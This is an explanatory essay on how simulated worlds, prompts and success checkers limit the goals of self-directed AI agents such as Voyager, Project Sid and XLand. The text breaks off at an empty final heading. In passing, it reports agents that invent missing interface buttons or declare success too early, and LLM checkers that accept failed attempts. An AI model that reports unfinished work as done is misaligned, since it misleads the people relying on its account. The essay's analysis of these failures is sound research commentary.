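# How Sandboxed Worlds Limit the Goals of Open-Ended AI Agents, and What Happens When the Agents Leave Them

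## Goals, goal spaces and the worlds agents are tested in

An autotelic agent is an AI agent that sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The word comes from the Greek *auto* (self) and *telos* (goal). Researchers build such agents partly to model how children learn through play, and partly because nobody can list in advance every skill a versatile machine might need. Most of this work has taken place in games and simulators, where many of the goals an agent could name are impossible and the possible ones rarely affect anyone. More recently, developers have put agents that invent their own tasks on real websites and in buildings with real robots, where other goals are possible and other people are present.

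### Environments, goals and agents that choose them

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. An environment has four parts: the states it can be in, the actions the agent can take, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a distribution over starting states. In a text game set in a kitchen, a state records where everything is, "take the knife" is an action, and the transition rule specifies that the agent then holds the knife. An episode is one run from a starting state to a stopping point, often a fixed number of steps later. A reset then returns the environment to a starting state.

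In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) surveys agents that have no such function and must supply their own rewards through goals. It defines a goal as a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description the agent can use, such as a sentence, a pair of coordinates or an encoded image, and *R* is a function that measures progress towards what *z* describes. The underlying idea is that a goal is a condition on states. For example, "the knife is in the drawer" is true in some states of the kitchen and not in others. The condition can pick out a single point in a maze, or it can be as loose as "find a red object or a wooden one". An agent's goal space is the set of all goals it can represent and pursue.

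An autotelic agent repeatedly resets the environment, observes the starting state, samples a goal, acts towards it, stores what happened and scores the record with its own reward function. It can also learn from failures by relabeling them with the outcome they reached. If it tries to put a knife in a drawer but leaves it on the counter, it can use that attempt as an example of how to put a knife on a counter.

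Definitions differ on how much of this the agent must do alone. The survey counts any agent that selects its own goals as autotelic, even if engineers wrote the list of possible goals and the tests for whether they have been met. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) also requires the process that generates the goals to lie fully inside the agent. It calls an agent extrinsic if its goals come from outside, and teachable if other agents can influence its internal goal generator. An agent whose developers have written "explore as widely as you can" into a language model's prompt does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

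The same paper defines "open-ended", a word that much of the literature uses without defining. A process is open-ended for an observer if, however long it has run, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. Strictly speaking, a finite list of goals therefore cannot qualify. Counting to ever larger numbers is open-ended, at least for an undemanding observer, so the number of goals is a poor measure of their range.

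### Why the work grew up in simulators

Developmental roboticists, who take child development as their model, first had physical robots learn to move about, handle soft objects and use tools. Research shifted towards simulation with the arrival of deep reinforcement learning, which needs very many attempts and runs well on large computing clusters. For example, *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to act in a text world for 500,000 episodes with each of eight random seeds. A robot that took one minute per attempt and never stopped would need more than eleven months for a single run. Someone would also have to restore the room after each attempt, and some changes, such as slicing a potato, cannot be undone.

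Checking success is also easier in a simulator. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) reward an agent for reaching goals that a language model suggests, which requires a description in words of what the agent has just done. A program can write that description from the simulator's true state, whereas a real-world version would need object detectors or captioning models that make mistakes. Text worlds are simpler still. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) recommend them because goals and observations are both text, so the agent does not have to connect words to pixels.

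Sandboxes also offer safety. A sandbox is an environment built so that events inside it have little or no effect outside. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *VOYAGER*, call Minecraft, the block-building game in which the language-model agent Voyager invents its own tasks, "safe and harmless". This kind of safety limits the consequences of an agent's actions without restricting its goals, so an agent can still decide to burn down a village in the game, and may well succeed. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, remark that an agent that made decisions without any constraint would be useless, "perhaps even dangerous". Because games limit the danger, researchers using them could mostly concentrate on making agents useful.

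### Three sets of goals

Some shorthand helps from here on. It is not standard notation in the field.

- *S* is the set of goals that the agent can state.
- *F*(*E*) is the set of goals that are feasible in environment *E*: some way of acting that is open to the agent leads from the starting state to the goal before the episode ends.
- *C* is the set of goals whose success the agent's checker can judge correctly.

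The goals that an agent successfully pursues, and knows it has reached, lie in the overlap *S* ∩ *F*(*E*) ∩ *C*. A feasible goal can still be hard to reach. Gaven and colleagues measure an agent's competence at a goal *g* as the probability *P*<sub>π</sub>(*g*) that its policy π, its rule for choosing actions, reaches *g* within a fixed number of steps. In those terms, *g* belongs to *F*(*E*) if *P*<sub>π</sub>(*g*) is above zero for at least one policy, even if the agent has not yet learned that policy.

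*S* can be far larger than *F*(*E*). Little-Zoo, a text world by Gaven and colleagues, has about 20 million goals, each combining an instruction with a set of objects in the scene. Growing a lion takes a chain of steps that begins with water and a plant, so "grow lion" is feasible in a scene with the right objects and impossible in one without water. About 80% of these goals are impossible. Another 16% only require the agent to grasp something, and 0.1% involve growing a carnivore.

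The gap is deliberate in Little-Zoo, but it also appears when a language model proposes the goals. Du and colleagues classified the goals that Codex, a 2021 OpenAI model, suggested in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Of these, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. About 5% were reasonable but ruled out by the game's physics, such as building a house. A further 13.6% did not fit the situation, and 16.4% went against common sense. The experimenters had added actions like "eat zombie" to the game, which left plenty of room for nonsensical suggestions.

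People who evaluate agents on ordinary computers now need something like *F*(*E*) too. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), evaluators mark whether the current environment permits each subgoal, and the reasons for a "no" include application bugs, missing files and a "sandbox limitation". *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) treats a task as infeasible when the available tools and environment lack a capability it requires, and measures how often agents continue anyway.

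*C* is the least exact of the three sets because checkers make errors. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used an early ChatGPT model to judge whether their agent had reached its goals in a text kitchen. Compared with human labels on 100 episodes, the model missed about 9% of the true successes and wrongly accepted about 9% of the failures. False successes make up a larger share of the record when many goals are impossible. Suppose an agent tries 100 goals, 80 of which are impossible, and reaches half of the other 20. A checker with those error rates would accept about nine of the ten real successes and about eight of the 90 failures, so nearly half of the agent's recorded skills would be false. Little-Zoo avoids this problem with an exact success test. Agents can also introduce errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of instructions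 that do not match the environment, describes agents that invent missing buttons or report success too early.

When developers move an agent to another environment, *E* changes, *C* often changes too, and *S* stays the same. Sometimes *E* changes without a move. Voyager's goal generator occasionally produced the goal of obtaining a copper sword, which Minecraft did not have in 2023. Viberg (2025) announced a new version of the game in *Play The Copper Age today* on 30 September 2025, and Minecraft's release notes list a copper sword among the additions, so the goal is now feasible.

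### Six goals in two places

Suppose developers first run an agent that can state six goals in a text-based kitchen simulation with a knife, a potato and a cookbook, and then run it in a web browser signed in to someone's real email and shopping accounts.

| Goal | Text kitchen | Browser with real accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Slice the potato | In the overlap | Not feasible |
| Find a recipe that uses potatoes | In the overlap | In the overlap |
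| Order a kilo of potatoes | Not feasible | In the overlap |
| Delete every email in the inbox | Not feasible | In the overlap |
| Persuade a stranger to cook potatoes tonight | Not feasible | Feasible, but the agent cannot check it |
| Find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago | Not feasible | Not feasible |

The overlap grows only from two goals to three, but the agent can now spend someone's money and destroy their correspondence, goals it could already state in the kitchen. The agent can also persuade the stranger by posting a message, but a checker can't confirm that it worked, because what happens in the stranger's kitchen never appears on a web page. In the game, a checker could read a complete log of events.

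The last goal comes from an experiment in *Just Do It!?* (2025), in which an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 received a user instruction to find such a video. YouTube dates from 2005, so the search was hopeless. The agent never recognised this. It sorted the results by upload date and kept scrolling.

### Restrictions with and without a rule

An implicit restriction is a limit on goals that follows from how the environment or the interface is built, with no rule that states it. The agent in the kitchen game, for example, could not tamper with an inbox because the game had none. Interfaces can also be quite restrictive. The kitchen game that Colas and colleagues used has 143 possible actions, but at any step it offers the agent only the 30 to 50 that make sense in the current situation, so an agent without the knife cannot even try to slice.

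An explicit restriction is a limit that someone has written down as a rule, a filter, a permission or a budget. For example, the Crafter agent's designers discarded any suggested goal that the agent had already achieved in the same episode. In another version of the method, the system prompts the language model with a yes-or-no question about whether the agent should do a given thing, and accepts the goal only if "yes" is more probable than "no". Both are task filters, which accept or reject a proposed goal before the agent acts on it. An agent can misread an explicit rule or find a way round it, but it cannot use an inbox in a world that doesn't have one.

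### Which goals get proposed

An environment limits which goals can succeed. Whether it also limits which goals an agent proposes depends largely on where the goals come from.

In most of the systems that the survey by Colas and colleagues covers, engineers fixed the goal space in advance. One example is XLand, DeepMind's family of generated game worlds, where goals are built from predicates such as "near" and "holding". In these systems the designers limit *S* directly. Other agents learn what counts as a goal from the states they have visited. According to the survey, they can then sample only goals that lie between ones they have already met, so the world limits what they can propose. Teodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that when an agent learns language inside a text world, that world limits its language. They also say that an agent can get past this limit with a pretrained language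 model, which brings in knowledge from elsewhere.

The kitchen agent, which used such a model to generate goals, could in principle pursue any goal expressible in words, and it produced around 9,000 distinct descriptions of things it had achieved in 10,000 episodes. But when the language model proposed more complex goals, nearly all of them were some kind of recipe. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the kitchen environment. That is plausible, but the prompt may also explain much of it, because each prompt contained the agent's previous episode in that kitchen and up to 60 goals it had already reached, and the model had to assemble its new goal from items on that list.

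Crafter pulls the other way. Codex received a description of the agent's surroundings and a list of permitted verbs, and a third of its suggestions still ignored the situation or common sense. Current models would probably do better than one from 2021, although the endless search for a 46-year-old video suggests that the problem has not gone away. (That goal came from a user, so it shows a failure to notice infeasibility rather than a failure to propose well.)

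In Little-Zoo, the third mechanism is learning. Gaven and colleagues' agent first samples goals at random, predicts its own progress on each, and gradually shifts its practice to goals where that progress is changing. By the end of training, its internal representation separated most of the impossible goals from the rest. *S* did not shrink, and a fifth of the sampling stayed random throughout, but the agent's failures changed which goals it chose. In the kitchen, Crafter and Little-Zoo, the environment influenced the choice of goals only through a channel the designers had built: a transcript, a description of the scene, or a record of past results.

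## How Minecraft and its own design limit Voyager's goals

Wang and colleagues built Voyager in 2023 to play Minecraft without a list of tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, proposes each task, writes a program to carry it out and judges the result. The model's weights never change, so Voyager stores everything it learns in programs and lists of past tasks. Voyager is old by the standards of 2026, but the paper includes its full prompts, so each limit on its goals can be traced to a particular source, and many of these limits come from outside Minecraft.

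Minecraft's world is made of blocks. A player breaks blocks, collects the material and crafts it into tools, and better tools give access to harder materials. Mining diamond, for example, requires an iron pickaxe, and mining the iron ore for that pickaxe requires a stone one. Players can also build with blocks, plant crops, fight monsters and trade with villagers.

### The loop

1. GPT-4 reads a text description of the player's situation (inventory, equipment, position, the names of nearby blocks and so on), along with the tasks it has completed and failed. It then proposes one new task, such as mining three logs.
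2. Voyager searches its skill library for the five stored programs most relevant to the task and shows them to GPT-4, which writes a new program in JavaScript. The program controls the player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots.
3. The program runs in the game. It returns any errors, as well as messages about its progress, for example that the player needs seven more iron ingots to make a chestplate.
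4. A separate call to GPT-4 acts as the success checker. It receives the task and the player's new status, decides whether the task is complete, and if not suggests what to do differently.
5. After a failure, GPT-4 revises the program with the help of the messages, errors and suggestions. It gets four attempts in all.
6. If the checker accepts the result, the program joins the skill library and the task joins the list of completed tasks. Otherwise the task joins the list of failed ones. Either way, GPT-4 then proposes another task.

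In one case GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an acacia axe. Minecraft has several kinds of wood, including acacia, but only one type of wooden axe. The program stopped with an error because no item had that name, and on the next attempt GPT-4 made a wooden axe out of acacia planks.

GPT-4 has very little information when it proposes the first tasks. After five completed tasks, Voyager adds nearby creatures to the description it gives GPT-4. It adds the biome (the type of landscape) after ten, and health, hunger and time of day after 15. From then on, the cheaper GPT-3.5 also writes questions about the game, such as how to obtain diamond ore, and answers them from its own knowledge or a Minecraft wiki. Voyager includes the answers in GPT-4's next prompt, so its goals draw on what people have written about Minecraft as well as on what the player has encountered.

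### Four layers of limits

Apart from bad luck or bad code, Voyager may not achieve a goal for four reasons. The game may lack the item or the recipe. The supplied functions may not cover the necessary action. The checker may be unable to verify the goal from the player's status. Finally, the prompt may rule the goal out. The game and the functions determine *F*(*E*), the feasible goals. The checker determines *C*, and the prompt's rules narrow the goals GPT-4 proposes from *S*.

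| Goal | Game in 2023 | Functions | Checker | Prompt's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft an iron chestplate | Possible | Supplied | Can judge it | Allow it |
| Craft a copper sword | No such item | Supplied | Can judge it | Allow it |
| Plant a wheat seed | Possible | Supplied | Can judge it, roughly | Exclude it |
| Place four torches | Possible | Supplied | Cannot count them | Exclude it |
| Build a house | Possible | Supplied | Cannot see its shape | Exclude it |
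| Trade with a villager | Possible | None for trading | Can judge some trades | Exclude it |

Of these six goals, Minecraft blocks only the copper sword. Its recipes make some goals impossible and only delay others. For example, GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, which never works. A diamond tool is possible from the start but requires a long chain of steps, and Voyager made one in only one of three runs, after 102 rounds of writing code.

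The functions that Voyager's programs can call restrict its goals fairly loosely. Voyager includes eight functions for exploring, mining, crafting, placing, smelting, killing, and moving items into or out of a chest. Mineflayer adds others for walking, eating, fishing, sleeping, and using items or doors, and GPT-4 can combine all of these in its own programs. Some restrictions at this level don't come from Minecraft. For example, the prompt forbids programs to search for blocks more than 32 blocks away. An agent that plays from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, such as Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, faces different limits in the same game.

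Voyager's prompt excludes placing blocks as a goal, even though Voyager routinely places them as a step towards other goals. For example, it has to set down a furnace to smelt iron, and one of its stored programs finds a free spot next to the player and puts a furnace there.

### What the checker can see

The checker receives the player's status after the program has run: biome, time, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory, the contents of chests and the names of nearby blocks. It gets no image and no record of the earlier status, so it has to infer success from the final status. For example, it accepts rotten flesh in the inventory as proof that the player killed a zombie, and a full hunger bar as proof that the player ate something.

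Such inferences can produce both false failures and false successes. Wang and colleagues report that the checker sometimes failed to recognise string as a sign that the player had beaten a spider. In an example from the checker's prompt, five pieces of raw iron in the inventory count as proof that the player has mined five iron ore, so the checker could report success even if the player already had the iron before starting the task.

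This method fails for the task of placing four torches because the status lists the names of nearby blocks but not their number or position, so "torch" would appear whether the player had placed one or four. A house is harder still, since its shape matters.

Neither Minecraft nor working in text makes any of this necessary. The game stores the exact type of every block, and Voyager's programs can call a Mineflayer function that returns the block at any given position. A checker with access to that function could count torches or compare a wall with its plan. Voyager instead gives its checker a short status report, which was enough to check collecting and crafting tasks.

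### What the prompt rules out

GPT-4 chooses tasks under eight numbered rules. Several are advice to choose tasks that are specific, novel and not too hard, and to repeat tasks only when necessary. One rule sets the format, with the template "Mine [quantity] [block]" and similar ones for crafting, smelting, killing, cooking and equipping. Another forbids building or digging a shelter, even at night. The last rule excludes any task that can't be verified from the player's status alone, and explicitly rules out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks.

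The Voyager paper gives three reasons for nearly the same ban on building. It excludes shelters by preference, so that the agent explores rather than stays in one place. It excludes placing and building because someone would have to look at the screen to confirm the result. Its prompt asking GPT-3.5 for questions about the game also excludes building, but because it is too hard, which is a judgement about what GPT-4 could do in 2023.

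The ban on planting is broader than the checker requires. The checker's prompt includes an example in which the task is to plant a wheat seed, and the right answer is to accept the task as complete because farmland and wheat are among the nearby blocks. This check is rough, since a villager's field would also pass it, but it was available, and GPT-4 was still instructed never to propose planting.

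All of these rules are instructions to GPT-4, and no code enforces them. In the published pseudocode, whatever task GPT-4 proposes goes straight to the programming step. Voyager therefore avoided building only to the extent that GPT-4 followed its instructions.

The prompt also gives GPT-4 an overall purpose, to discover and accomplish as many diverse things as possible and become the best Minecraft player in the world. GPT-4 chooses individual tasks to serve this purpose, which Voyager's designers set. Many people play Minecraft mainly to build, but someone who watched Voyager play for a day without reading the prompts might conclude that the game is about collecting things.

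### Too hard or impossible

When Voyager gives up on a task, it adds the task to a list without recording why it failed. GPT-4 receives this list in later rounds under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard". The list can include an iron chestplate because the player ran out of attempts before finding enough iron, a copper sword because the game has no such item, and "kill a spider" because the checker overlooked the string.

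Voyager briefly has the information to tell these cases apart. A message about missing materials lists what the player still needs, whereas an error about an unknown item name means that practice will not help. Voyager sometimes gets from a single error message what the Little-Zoo agent needed many thousands of episodes to learn. GPT-4 sees both messages while it revises a program, but Voyager adds neither to the list, so the goal generator cannot learn from them.

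This can hurt the agent in two ways. GPT-4 may propose an impossible task again, since Voyager is designed to let it return to failed tasks, and each retry uses up to four of the 160 rounds in a run. Or GPT-4 may take the heading literally and avoid a task that has since become easy.

### The copper sword

Wang and colleagues classify some of GPT-4's proposals as hallucinations, such as a copper sword and a copper chestplate. Both were reasonable guesses. Players could already make swords of wood, stone, iron, gold and diamond. Copper had been in the game since 2021, according to Minecraft's announcement of its 2025 update, and Voyager obtained copper ingots in all three of its main runs.

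In 2023, GPT-4 could have proposed "Craft 1 copper sword", which fits the required format and breaks no rule. Its program would probably have called the crafting function, which would have stopped with an error because no item had that name. GPT-4 might then have made a different sword, as it did with the acacia axe, but the checker would have failed the attempt because there was no copper sword in the inventory. After four attempts, the task would have gone on the failed list.

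The update that Viberg announced removes the obstacle. Its official page, Minecraft's *The Copper Age*, lists both the sword and the chestplate, and according to Minecraft's notes for a test version, players craft them from copper ingots. Proposing this equipment was a hallucination in 2023 but is now a sensible plan, although GPT-4, the checker and the rules have not changed.

The software around the model does need updating. The server has to run the new version of the game (Java Edition 1.21.9), and the table of item names that Voyager's crafting function uses has to include the new items. An agent that kept its records from before the update would also still see the copper sword listed among the tasks that are too hard, even though the game would now allow it.

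### How much the choice of goals matters

In its main test, Voyager collected an average of 63 different items over three runs (63, 58 and 67), each with 160 rounds of writing code. That was 3.3 times as many as the next best agent, a version of AutoGPT, which divides a large goal into smaller ones.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the agent while leaving the game unchanged. In one test, they replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with random picks from a list of 101 items, and the count fell by 93%, to about four items. The count fell because the tasks came in a poor order. Voyager had previously obtained every item on the list, but random picks often required a tool long before the player had any way to mine the materials for it.

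The agent also did worse with a hand-written list of ten tasks leading up to a diamond than with tasks GPT-4 chose, though such a short list was unlikely to lead to much variety. Without the success checker, the number of items it found fell by 73%, to about 17. In that test, the agent made four attempts at every task, even if the first succeeded, and got no advice about what had gone wrong. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs instead of GPT-4, the agent found less than a fifth as many items.

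In a game with fixed rules, the number of items varied more than tenfold depending on how the agent chose its goals and judged its results. But item counts are a narrow measure that suits the tasks Voyager's rules allow. A finished house would add nothing to the total, so these experiments cannot show what the agent lost when its designers excluded building.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether Voyager's skills carried over to a new Minecraft world. Voyager started with an empty inventory and had four tasks: obtaining a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. It succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 19 rounds each. Without its stored skills, it succeeded in 11 of the 12 but took around 30 rounds.

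The new world had different hills and caves, but the blocks, recipes and functions were the same. A stored program for making an iron pickaxe should work on any map that has iron, because the recipe is the same. The test is good evidence of transfer between maps, but not of transfer to a world with different rules. Because the researchers set the tasks, it also doesn't show which goals Voyager would have proposed in the new world.

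### Building after all

If the ban on building comes from Voyager and not from Minecraft, it should be possible to lift it without changing the game. Wang and colleagues did this in a demonstration where a person helped Voyager. The person can do the checker's job by looking at the screen, or the goal generator's job by dividing a building project into small steps. With this help, Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, an obsidian frame that leads to another dimension.

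*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) replaced the person with a model that accepts images, switching from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. The model received a screenshot from the player's viewpoint when it proposed a task, wrote a program and checked the result. Over 12 runs of 50 rounds each, the new agent completed an average of 2.75 different structures, and 39% of its attempts at building tasks succeeded. In a separate test, the researchers chose the structures and gave the agent ten attempts at each. It built seven poles and six staircases, but only two walls, two pyramids and one portal.

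Besides adding screenshots, Smyth and Suglia deleted the rules against placing and building and changed the agent's overall goal to becoming the best Minecraft builder in the world. In an earlier experiment, they had added screenshots but kept the old rules, and the agent's progress towards an iron pickaxe hardly changed. They did not test the new rules without screenshots, so the effect of the screenshots cannot be separated from the effect of the new rules. The new prompt also shifts the agent's goals more than it broadens them, because the agent now gathers resources mostly for its next building.

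The checker can judge a structure from a screenshot only if the player is looking at it from a good position, so Smyth and Suglia tell the agent to step at least four blocks back, climb a small pole of dirt and look at what it has just built. The checker still accepted two incorrect pyramids.

More recent work suggests that building does not require sight. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game's longest chain of tasks. Like Voyager, the agents wrote programs for Mineflayer and read the text that came back. They killed the dragon in a little over 27 hours, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times.

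On the way they built a Nether portal, a bridge across a lake of lava, and shelters with ceilings two blocks high, which were too low for the tall Endermen they were hunting. Their instructions had no ban on building and permitted any means within the rules of the game's survival mode. All of these structures were steps towards a goal that the researchers had set, so the run does not reveal what such agents would build if they chose for themselves. But text and Mineflayer were clearly enough for the job, given a much stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023. (The server ran version 1.20.4 of the game, so a copper sword was still impossible there.)

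### Goals that need other players

Voyager plays alone, so it cannot persuade another player to share food, whatever items and recipes the game offers. Its programs can post messages in the game's chat, but only GPT-4 reads them, and it uses them to revise its code.

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) put many language-model agents on the same Minecraft server. The researchers tried more than 1,000 at once, but the server could not keep up, and their largest usable simulation had 500. In a smaller one, 30 agents with identical personalities started in a village with a shared instruction to survive and create an efficient community. Every five to ten seconds, each agent generated a goal for itself based on what the others were doing. Within 20 minutes the agents had settled into roles such as farmer, miner, guard and engineer. When the researchers removed the module that tracks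 other agents' intentions, the agents' roles were more alike and did not last.

In another experiment, 25 agents lived under a tax law that required them to put 20% of their belongings into shared chests. They paid about that much on average, even though there were no police. Three further agents campaigned against the tax, the population voted to lower it to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. In the simulation with 500 agents, 20 priests of the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion, tried to convert everyone else. The number of converts was still growing after two hours.

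The researchers wrote the priests' zeal and the campaigners' opinions into their prompts, so those goals were not the agents' own. The village roles are better evidence because the agents generated the goals behind them, although the shared instruction still influenced which roles appeared. A village with a military purpose produced scouts and strategists, and one with an artistic purpose produced curators. None of this needed new blocks or recipes. Other agents are part of an agent's environment, and adding them made taxes, campaigns and conversions feasible.

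Social goals are also harder to check than mining or crafting. Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a convert if it used a phrase like "Spaghetti Monster", so an agent that mocked the religion would also have counted.

These agents are also barred from building. The prompt that generates their goals contains the sentence "You CANNOT BUILD" and an instruction not to choose to be builders. Ahn and colleagues count the agents' lack of vision and spatial reasoning among the project's main limitations. Agents in the artistic village were instructed to create thriving "culture, architecture, and art" despite the ban on building. A language model that later sorted agents into roles still classified some agents in the project as builders, though they mostly crafted fences.

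### Safety without safety rules

Voyager's eight rules keep its tasks novel, manageable and easy to check, but none is about harm. Killing creatures is one of the suggested kinds of task, and the function for doing so attacks the nearest creature with a given name, whether it is a villager or a zombie.

Mistakes set Voyager's player back very little. When it dies, it comes back to life nearby with its whole inventory, which is one reason Ahn and colleagues warn against comparing their agents' item counts directly with Voyager's. The agents that hunted the dragon lost more by dying, because they dropped what they were carrying and had to recover it before it vanished. They still sometimes jumped into the void on purpose, because dying returned them quickly to their beds. All four once did this within six minutes so that the game would reset a stuck dragon.

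Wang and colleagues could leave out rules about harm because Voyager acts in a harmless game. They write that anyone who applies its design to physical robots would have to add safety constraints. Voyager's existing rules would be a poor substitute, because they would stop a robot from proposing to put a cup on a shelf, which is a placing task, but not from proposing to cut a power cable. The developers of AutoRT, a later system in which robots propose their own tasks in real buildings, had to write different kinds of rules.

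## Procedurally generated worlds: many goals of few kinds

Minecraft generates its maps procedurally, which means an algorithm assembles each world from a fixed set of parts and rules. Voyager's stored programs still worked on a new map because only the arrangement of the parts had changed. Other researchers generate goals in the same way. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepMind's XLand, a family of 3D game worlds with more goals than any agent could attempt. All of these goals concern four physical relations between coloured shapes, floors and players.

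### What varies and what stays fixed

An XLand task combines a world, a goal for each player and a policy for each of the other players. An algorithm makes each world by laying tiles on a grid at up to six heights and joining the levels with ramps. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10<sup>16</sup> usable layouts. The algorithm then adds cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and varies their sizes and the lighting. Up to three players take part, each with one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to its starting position.

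Every task has the same physics, the same player controls, and four walls around the playing area. Each episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, and the vocabulary for goals is fixed.

Some fixed features are easy to overlook. For example, the generator never produces a chasm that a player can't climb out of. When the researchers built one by hand, their trained agents fell in and stayed there.

### Goals made of four relations

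Stooke and colleagues call a basic statement about the world, such as "the yellow sphere is near the black cube", a predicate. Formally, a predicate is a function φ that returns 1 if the statement is true of the current state *s* and 0 otherwise. The paper lists 212 predicates, which use four relations.

| Relation | When it is true | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| see | A player has something in view, or nothing blocks the line between two things | 74 |
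| on | An object or player touches a floor of a given colour | 66 |
| near | Two things are at most a metre apart | 54 |
| hold | A player is holding an object | 18 |

A goal joins predicates with "and" to make options, and joins the options with "or". Any predicate can also carry a "not". In one of the paper's examples, the agent can either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who is not holding it. In symbols:

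*g* = (φ<sub>1</sub> ∧ φ<sub>2</sub>) ∨ (φ<sub>2</sub> ∧ φ<sub>3</sub> ∧ φ<sub>4</sub>)

- φ<sub>1</sub> = hold(me, purple sphere)
- φ<sub>2</sub> = near(me, yellow sphere)
- φ<sub>3</sub> = see(me, opponent)
- φ<sub>4</sub> = not(hold(opponent, yellow sphere))

If φ<sub>*ij*</sub> is the *j*th predicate of the *i*th option, the reward at each step is:

*r*<sub>*g*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*i*</sub> min<sub>*j*</sub> φ<sub>*ij*</sub>(*s*)

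The minimum for an option is 1 only if all its predicates are true, and the maximum across options is 1 if at least one option has a minimum of 1. Suppose the agent stands next to the yellow sphere, holding nothing, and sees an opponent who is also holding nothing. The first option gives min(0, 1) = 0 and the second gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, so the reward is 1. If the opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, the reward drops to 0.

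The agent collects this reward at every step, so it does best by reaching a rewarding state quickly and staying there. The formula depends only on the current state, so it can't express goals about order or the past. For example, an XLand goal can't require an agent to visit the blue floor before the grey one, or to put a cube back where it found it.

Many XLand goals are competitive. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. The harshest thing a player can do to another is tag them, which removes them for three seconds. No predicate refers to injury, property, money or consent, so XLand's generator cannot state a goal about them. XLand therefore limits the goals that the system can state (*S*) as well as those it can achieve. In Minecraft, by contrast, GPT-4 could have proposed robbing a villager, whether or not the game allowed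 it.

### Counting the goals

Stooke and colleagues consider goals with three options of three predicates each, drawn from about 200 predicates. They report more than 10<sup>18</sup> such goals and more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games, each pairing two goals. An exact count is difficult because differently worded goals can reward the same states, so the researchers prove lower and upper bounds.

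The lower bound covers only goals that never use a predicate twice. The formula treats half of the 200 predicates as negations of the other half, which leaves 100 to choose from. It then sets a few aside and picks three from 97 for the first option, three from 94 for the second and three from 91 for the third. Each of the nine can appear with or without "not", which multiplies the total by 2<sup>9</sup>. The order of the three options makes no difference, which divides it by six:

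(97 choose 3) × (94 choose 3) × (91 choose 3) × 2<sup>9</sup> ÷ 6 ≈ 2.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>

The upper bound allows any three of the 200 predicates in each option:

(200 choose 3)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup>

The reported figure of 10<sup>18</sup> goals lies between these bounds, so it could be right, but the theorem does not prove it. For two-player games, the same formulas give bounds of 2.1 × 10<sup>34</sup> and 5.1 × 10<sup>36</sup>, so the reported 10<sup>37</sup> exceeds the upper bound.

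The mismatch may come from how the paper counts negations. Its list of 212 predicates contains none. If adding the negations doubles the list to 424, the lower bound rises to about 2.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> goals and 3 × 10<sup>40</sup> games. Both of the paper's claims then hold comfortably, although its worked example does not support them as printed.

An agent that spent one two-minute episode on each of 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> goals, the smallest of these totals, would need nearly 800 billion years. Yet all of those goals are about what is near, on, held by or visible to something else. Adding green objects to XLand's black, purple and yellow ones would raise the upper bound about 35-fold without introducing a new kind of goal.

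### Which goals the agent practises

XLand's agents do not choose their own goals, so they are not autotelic. A generator proposes tasks, and a filter decides which to use for training. For each task, the filter runs the agent for ten episodes and a policy that acts at random for another ten. It accepts the task if the agent rarely gets a high score, the agent reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly.

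An impossible task always fails this test, because the agent can't beat the random policy if neither ever scores. A task that is too hard for the agent at the moment also fails. Like Voyager's list of failed tasks, the filter doesn't distinguish the two, but this causes less trouble in XLand because the filter tests new proposals against the agent's current ability, so goals that were once too hard can pass later. In one experiment, removing the filter reduced performance by about 65%.

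The final agent, trained on about 700,000 games, earned some reward in 95% of test tasks, none of which had appeared in training. Stooke and colleagues examined the rest and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. One task was impossible because of a physics bug that put an object out of reach. The others required the agent to make another player hold an object or stand on a particular floor, and XLand gives players no way to force this.

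Whether such a goal is feasible depends on the other player. In one hand-made task, the other player followed the agent around, so the agent could lead it to the right floor. The agent failed to do this at first, but learned to after another 30 minutes of training on that task. The map, controls and physics were of the usual kind, but a more compliant opponent made a previously impossible goal fairly easy.

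### New rules for old relations

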